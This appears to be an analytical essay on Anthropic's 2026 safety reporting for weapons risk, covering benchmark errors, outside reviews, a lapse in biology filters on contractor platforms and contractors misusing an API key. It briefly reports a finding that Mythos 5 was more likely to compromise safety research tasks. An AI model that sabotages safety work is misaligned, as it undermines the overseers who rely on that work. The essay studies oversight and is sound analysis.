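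The doubt about the VCT is reasonable, but Anthropic calls its automated tests for known weapons "one indicator among several". The company wrote that it would have assumed the model had reached the lower threshold, CB-1, unless it found compelling evidence otherwise.

The author also argues that intelligence alone can't speed up biology much, because researchers still have to run slow experiments. Ho and Berg weighed a similar argument about hands-on skill a year earlier. Anthropic doesn't assume otherwise in the card. Its reviewers found that the model underestimated how laboratory failures add up, and the company counted such poor judgement as a reason to place the model below CB-2.

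The essay discusses only the automated tests and leaves out a result that is more open to criticism. Anthropic's strongest single sign of CB-2 ability came from an exercise in which three plant-disease specialists and three generalist biologists, each paired with an AI expert, planned how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

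If all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise, like the student experiment of 2023, had no comparison group working without it. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team tested that estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test whether the model's biological designs would work.

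### The errors in BioMysteryBench

The author could not see the risk tests and so judges Anthropic's competence by its public work, including two blog posts, one about 20 chemistry problems and one about a tool for downloading virus data. The author thinks the problems were too easy and that the tool had little value because models were improving quickly without it. Scores on the tool's benchmark had risen from 16.9% to 91.3% in a year. That rise is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that abilities grow gradually enough for a measured response, though it may be weak evidence about weapons.

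The more serious charge concerns BioMysteryBench, a set of data-analysis puzzles. In *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*, Anthropic explains that it wanted to test whether models can find creative solutions to messy research problems. The author spent about an hour with the questions and reported faults in six:

- One asks which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes are from a mouse.
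- The sample that is supposed to be contaminated with a certain bacterium shows no sign of it, and closely matches a fungus instead.
- A question about the position of a DNA insertion has two equally correct answers, depending on how one counts.
- The official answer to a question about a species name is not the name of the species.
- In two others, the correct answers run in suspiciously neat numerical order, and OpenAI's coding agent reached different ones.

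The author also objects that Anthropic uses a model to grade short answers that a simple program could grade reliably. The author admits that some of the criticisms may be wrong, and the last two depend partly on another AI being right.

According to The Decoder, the benchmark had 99 questions, and each writer had to submit an analysis file proving that the data contained the signal. That check would not catch a wrong species name or an ambiguous position, but it would catch a missing signal, which makes the contamination question the most embarrassing of the six.

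Even if all six faults are real, they do little to show that Anthropic exaggerates the danger. The company lists BioMysteryBench under general scientific abilities, not among its risk tests. A wrong answer key also usually lowers a good model's score, because the model loses marks for correct answers. The faults are evidence of careless checking, which is a fair reason to want to see the hidden tests.

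Outsiders could find these mistakes only because Anthropic had released the questions. By November, the testing company Vals AI (2026) had also used them to test models from several developers. All the leading scores it lists fit 270 graded answers, which could be 90 questions attempted three times. They do not fit 99 questions attempted any number of times up to ten. Someone seems to have dropped about nine questions, though the scores can't show who did it or whether the dropped questions were the faulty ones.

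### Hidden evidence of danger

How much a test result should change a reader's mind depends on how likely that result would be if the claim were false. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a test 90% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time. A pass then triples the odds that the model is dangerous. If the test is badly made and a harmless model would instead pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the odds by only about an eighth. A reader who can't see the test doesn't know which case applies, so they can't give the result much weight.

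The same is true of a reassuring result. A model's failure on the good test multiplies the odds that it is harmless by seven, while failure on the bad test only doubles them. A critic who refuses to accept OpenAI's unpublished reasons for calling o1-preview safe should be just as reluctant to accept Anthropic's unpublished reasons for calling Fable dangerous.

A company that warns its product is dangerous also advertises how powerful the product is, and the anonymous biologist accuses Anthropic of this sort of posturing. People often give such warnings more credit because they seem to go against the company's interests. That is partly right, since restrictions annoy customers.

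The filter made Anthropic's claims harder to check. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back private questions because Anthropic would keep all prompts for 30 days.

By August, Anthropic was making a stronger claim than it had in June. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it wrote that its assessments showed Fable could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". In the June card, it had written that the model could probably speed up expert teams and improve their chances. The card contained few comparisons with what such teams could do without the model, and one of those, a chemistry trial, had only three people in the internet-only group. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic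 has better evidence that it has not published.

### Precaution and the August update

Anthropic replies that it didn't need proof of danger to justify the filter, because misuse of a model in biology could be catastrophic, while rerouting a question about hay fever is a minor inconvenience. It also says the alternative was to delay Fable for everyone by weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

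This reasoning can justify a restriction even when the danger is unlikely. If a filter removes a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people, it saves ten lives on average. But if the chance is one in a billion, it saves a hundredth of a life, and it could easily cause more deaths than that by slowing medical research. Nobody has measured the probability, so the argument is much stronger for a temporary precaution that barely slows research than for a permanent one that slows it a lot. The biologist adds that restrictions are pointless because Chinese models would catch up in under a year. Supporters of the filter see that delay as its main benefit, because people could use it to prepare defences.

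On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the filter and said that in its own tests this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Unless the new filter also misses more harmful requests, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks in those tests came from questions the company now considers safe to answer. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but its announcement includes no figure for how many get through.

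Anthropic's looser biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5 mainly help patients, students and doctors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, and offered vetted access to its models instead.

Anthropic says only that it sought feedback from experts inside and outside the company, and does not credit the essay, the news coverage or any named critic with the change. It had said in the June system card, days before the essay appeared, that it had favoured broad coverage to launch quickly and would make the filter more precise later. The complaints may have sped up the change, but nothing Anthropic has published shows that they did.

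## Anthropic's 2026 reports, read with and without confidential access

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. A group of outside researchers checked this conclusion using only the published evidence. They agreed with it, but thought the assessment was too shallow to rely on for more powerful models.

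Other reviewers saw more than the public did. The testing organisation METR read non-public material behind one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and SecureBio tested an OpenAI model with its biology filter switched off. In August, Anthropic disclosed a failure in its biology safeguards that readers of its system cards could not have found.

### The experts behind the CB-2 verdict

Anthropic's case rested mostly on the weaknesses Mythos 5.1 showed when people worked with it or questioned it. Its strategic judgement was poor, its ideas were below an expert's standard, and its technical advice was poorly calibrated. The outside reviewers thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part in these exercises. Only three experts assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

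If three randomly chosen specialists all judged that the model fell short, as many as 63% of their colleagues could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation treats each judgement as a vote, which understates its value, because a chemist who finds a step that would fail has learned something definite about the model's advice, however many other chemists read it. But three people can't know every kind of chemical weapon, and the model may be better in the areas they don't know.

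Expert exercises are also slow. Anthropic published cards for new models in April, May, June and September 2026, and the reviewers doubted that such exercises could keep pace. Automated tests are quicker, but as far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not added one for CB-2 since the Claude Opus 4.8 card on 28 May.

The verdict also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold, which it changed in May. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company acknowledged in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, but said they did not meet the new threshold. By that admission, the models might have met the old threshold, which covered AI that could "significantly help" such people.

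Anthropic had been more confident in February, when it judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors produce novel weapons. Both reports gave the verdict "below the threshold", so someone who read only the verdicts would have missed the drop in confidence. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card did not mention it, although both reports were public.

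### The budget for the RNA task

The reviewers' most specific objection was about the RNA design task, the automated test that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.8. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model got a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), two hours of running time for its tools, and a GPU (a chip for heavy computation). The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and suspected that the model could have scored higher with more of them.

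They priced a million tokens at $50, the rate for Claude Fable 5.1, and an hour of a scientist's time at $150 to $250, their figure for what Anthropic pays researchers who combine biology and machine learning. At those prices, two to three hours of work costs $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as a million tokens. That ratio doesn't match the published range.

The reviewers did not show their calculations. They may have added the cost of the GPU to the model's side of the comparison, so the table below includes that cost at several prices to test this explanation.

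| Cost of the GPU | Model's total cost | Human cost as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | 6 to 15 |
| $5 an hour for two hours | $60 | 5 to 12.5 |
| $12.50 an hour for two hours | $75 | 4 to 10 |
| $50 an hour for two hours | $150 | 2 to 5 |

A single powerful GPU usually rents for a few dollars an hour, which explains only a little of the difference. Getting down to 2 would take a rate of $50 an hour, which is more typical of a server with many chips, and Anthropic mentions only one chip. The tool time probably adds little, since the tools would run on the same machine. The people presumably needed computers too, so it would be unfair to count hardware only for the model.

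The reviewers may instead have assumed that some people finished early. Forty minutes at $150 an hour comes to $100, or twice the cost of the tokens, and two hours at $250 an hour comes to $500, or ten times the cost. Those times would produce the reviewers' range exactly, but they are a guess. If participants used all the time they had, 6 to 15 times the token cost is the better estimate at the reviewers' own prices. The ratio could be higher still, because developers usually charge less for a model's input than for its output, and some of the million tokens were probably input.

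Equal spending is an odd standard for this test, though. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, far more than anyone could read in three hours. But CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which would have no reason to stop at $50 when ten million tokens would cost $500.

One remedy the reviewers suggested is that Anthropic could run the task with several token budgets and publish how the score changes, which avoids the question of fairness. The limit didn't lower the score if it stopped rising after a million tokens, but if it was still rising, the published score understates what the model can do. A higher score might not change the CB-2 verdict, which depended mainly on the experts, but it would remove one of the few pieces of evidence that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

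### Repeating the tests

Outsiders can't run this experiment because the sequences are private. The problem goes well beyond biology. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the research organisation Simula summarises a study by its Centre for AI Security and Safety. The researchers compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the reporting and did not test the models.

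The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others needed a very large amount of computing power or settings that the company does not offer to customers. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, in which a model has seen test material during training. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

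The researchers' main example of misleading presentation was the British AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic printed the result in the card, but under a reassuring headline. "Seven times" is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

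Close reading can also catch contradictions within a card. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of the same document, which had called the alignment risk "low" while a later section called it "very low". Readers could have noticed this by comparing the two passages. In the same update, Anthropic corrected its description of how it had graded an engineering benchmark. The description included a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the test, which readers could not have known from the card alone.

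A further difficulty in biology is that safeguards affect the scores. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio reports that some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family on its index of biological ability, because the newer ones refuse risky questions. SecureBio concludes that the models are still improving on the questions they do answer.

### What private access adds

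The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card were most troubled by the lack of outside checks on its chemical and biological findings. Anthropic had let outside organisations test a near-final version of the model for other risks. The card cites METR's findings as consistent with the company's assessment, but it discloses no independent assessment of the evidence on weapons.

There may have been private testing. In April, Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos Preview that outside groups, including government organisations, had tested that model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that it had used their results in its overall assessment. But readers can't tell from a general acknowledgement like this whether the testers agreed with the company.

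At a minimum, the reviewers wanted an assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's work on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a precedent. Unlike access to the model, which lets an assessor find out what the model can do, access to the company's files lets them check whether the company has described its evidence fairly.

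For its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biology filter on OpenAI's service turned off. The model beat all of SecureBio's human expert scores on knowledge tests. It also did well on longer tasks that required tools, but those results were less conclusive. An outsider with only the public model could not have separated its biological knowledge from the effect of the filter.

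SecureBio says in a statement of its principles that it asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters or safety training, and that it tells readers if its access was inadequate. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have results removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio sometimes takes money from companies to cover its costs, and it discloses this, but it never makes payment depend on the findings.

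SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely to itself. If a model does much better on the questions SecureBio has used with developers than on those it has kept back, the test may have been in the model's training data. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores and withholds the answers, to stop them from tailoring a model to particular questions. The public can't inspect SecureBio's tests or Anthropic's, but having to trust SecureBio is an improvement because it doesn't sell the model.

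Even so, SecureBio complains that access varies between developers and that companies often decide what an outside group may test. Nothing obliges the companies to act on the results. SecureBio wants the American government to require independent biology tests for any model it buys or uses, and to give some legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems it reveals.

### METR and the missing survey answer

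METR's review of the February Risk Report is a useful comparison, although it concerned a different danger, the automation of research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, based partly on an internal survey about how its staff used the model. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review.

In the review's executive summary, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that METR's earlier research had shown people answer such questions unreliably. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself. An attentive reader without confidential access could have made that last objection, and perhaps some of those about the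 survey.

Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". Finding this almost certainly required the individual responses, because a published total would look the same whether someone had said no or left the question blank.

The miscount probably made little difference by itself. Suppose 16 people took a survey, 15 said that a model could not do their job, and one didn't answer. At the 95% confidence level, up to 18% of similar staff might say that it could. Miscounting the blank as a no lowers that limit to 17%. The small sample matters far more than the mistake, and readers can judge the sample without private access if the company publishes the sample size.

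METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the report, but more evidence had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated an important field. METR's confidence in the conclusion came from this additional evidence, not from the private material, which revealed weaknesses in Anthropic's argument.

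The review also seems to have had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published two versions of its review, one of the original text and one that anticipated the changes. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It recommended that people read the original review, which describes what Anthropic wrote before anyone outside objected.

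METR's next review was more limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. They wrote that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made only minor changes after its feedback, without altering their conclusions.

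A veto is a problem even if a company never uses it. Readers of a published review can't know whether the company blocked others, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften a criticism without being asked. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the arrangement, and said they expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

The reviews also take time. METR published the first in May, about three months after the report it assessed, and the second on 20 October, more than two months after the August report. By then Anthropic had published the card for Mythos 5.1.

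### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. According to The Next Web, the section on chemical and biological weapons disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

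Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the precaution that Epoch AI's researchers had called largely justified had a large gap from the start. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who need help to make a known weapon.

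The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached reviewers. Anthropic could investigate only by going back to the raw transcripts.

In the February report, published while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its safeguards (a classifier guard is its term for an automatic filter). It now says that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and that the February rating should have been "low". Its summary gave no probabilities for these ratings, so readers can't tell how large the correction is.

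Anthropic's cards gave public readers one clue by mentioning that contractors help to train and attack its models. But the short passage on these workers in April's card for Mythos Preview covered fair pay and working conditions, not whether filters applied to them or who checked their backgrounds. A reader might have thought to ask about this, but could not have worked out the answer.

A reviewer with full access to the evidence behind the February rating might not have found the gap either. That evidence would have described the filters, the tests of the filters and the official exemptions. If Anthropic had left the feedback platforms out of its own analysis, they would probably have been missing from the files it handed over. The reviewer would have needed to ask for a list of every route to the models and compare it with the traffic the filters had processed.

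### How good was the search for misuse?

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check for harmful biology in every message people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The breakdown below comes from The Next Web's figures.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
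| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is probably right, but the red-teaming transcripts are a weak point. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so a malicious one would be hard to recognise, and Anthropic acknowledged that a threat actor could probably have been hired as one before April. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts (8%). Even if none of those 30 was concerning, up to about 34 of the 378 could have been, at the 95% confidence level. A small team could have read the other 348 fairly quickly, although that might not have been enough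 to identify a malicious red-teamer.

The search also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the right conversations. It checked what people had typed, and a harmless-looking question can sometimes get a dangerous answer. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would reveal little about what it missed. If 100 of the 133 million exchanges were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Anthropic could learn more by planting known harmful conversations among the ordinary ones and counting how many the model flagged. The Next Web's account mentions no such check.

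Anthropic raised its risk rating for February while maintaining that the gap had probably done no harm. These positions are consistent because the rating describes the risk the company was running at the time, while the search looked at what actually happened. A gap can make the risk higher than the company believed even if no harm results.

Anthropic disclosed another failure on the same platforms. In April 2026 it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without a biology filter that could block answers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning this. It reported that nobody had taken the models themselves or accessed customer data. An outsider did catch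 this problem, but the tip was about what people were doing, which no published document would have revealed.

### How the disclosure reached the public

Anthropic reported the gap itself, but in Section 4 of a 186-page document. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), published the same day, led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned AI and with an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Most other coverage also led with the misalignment rating.

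The next day a blog post for cybersecurity readers, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted the eleven-month gap and what it called a "quiet retroactive downgrade" of the February verdict. The Next Web then put the contractor conversations in its headline and argued that they were the most serious thing in the report. Neither publication had private information, but both made the disclosure easier to find. The Next Web also set it beside the earlier rating so people could see that Anthropic had been wrong.

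The choice of headline is debatable. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because it had become less certain, and said that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The filter failure was a known fault affecting tens of thousands of people, and it had made an earlier published conclusion wrong. But the failure had ended by August, while any problem with the newest models may be continuing.

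Anthropic also gave a reviewer that was not independent, an instance of its own model Claude Mythos 5, extensive access to internal messages, documents and code. It asked the model whether the draft section on misalignment left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. The 24-minute review called the section candid and largely faithful, but objected that one part was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but published the section without fully addressing them.

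Only someone who has read the hidden text can object to a redaction. The February report's table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so a public reader can't tell its subject. But Anthropic trains Claude, chose the question, and decided whether to publish the answer. An outside reviewer would need the same files and more freedom to choose questions and publish answers.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for such a review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi urged the Trust to ask for one at least for the next report. Anthropic gave the trustees a good reason to ask when it wrote that finding the filter gap suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".
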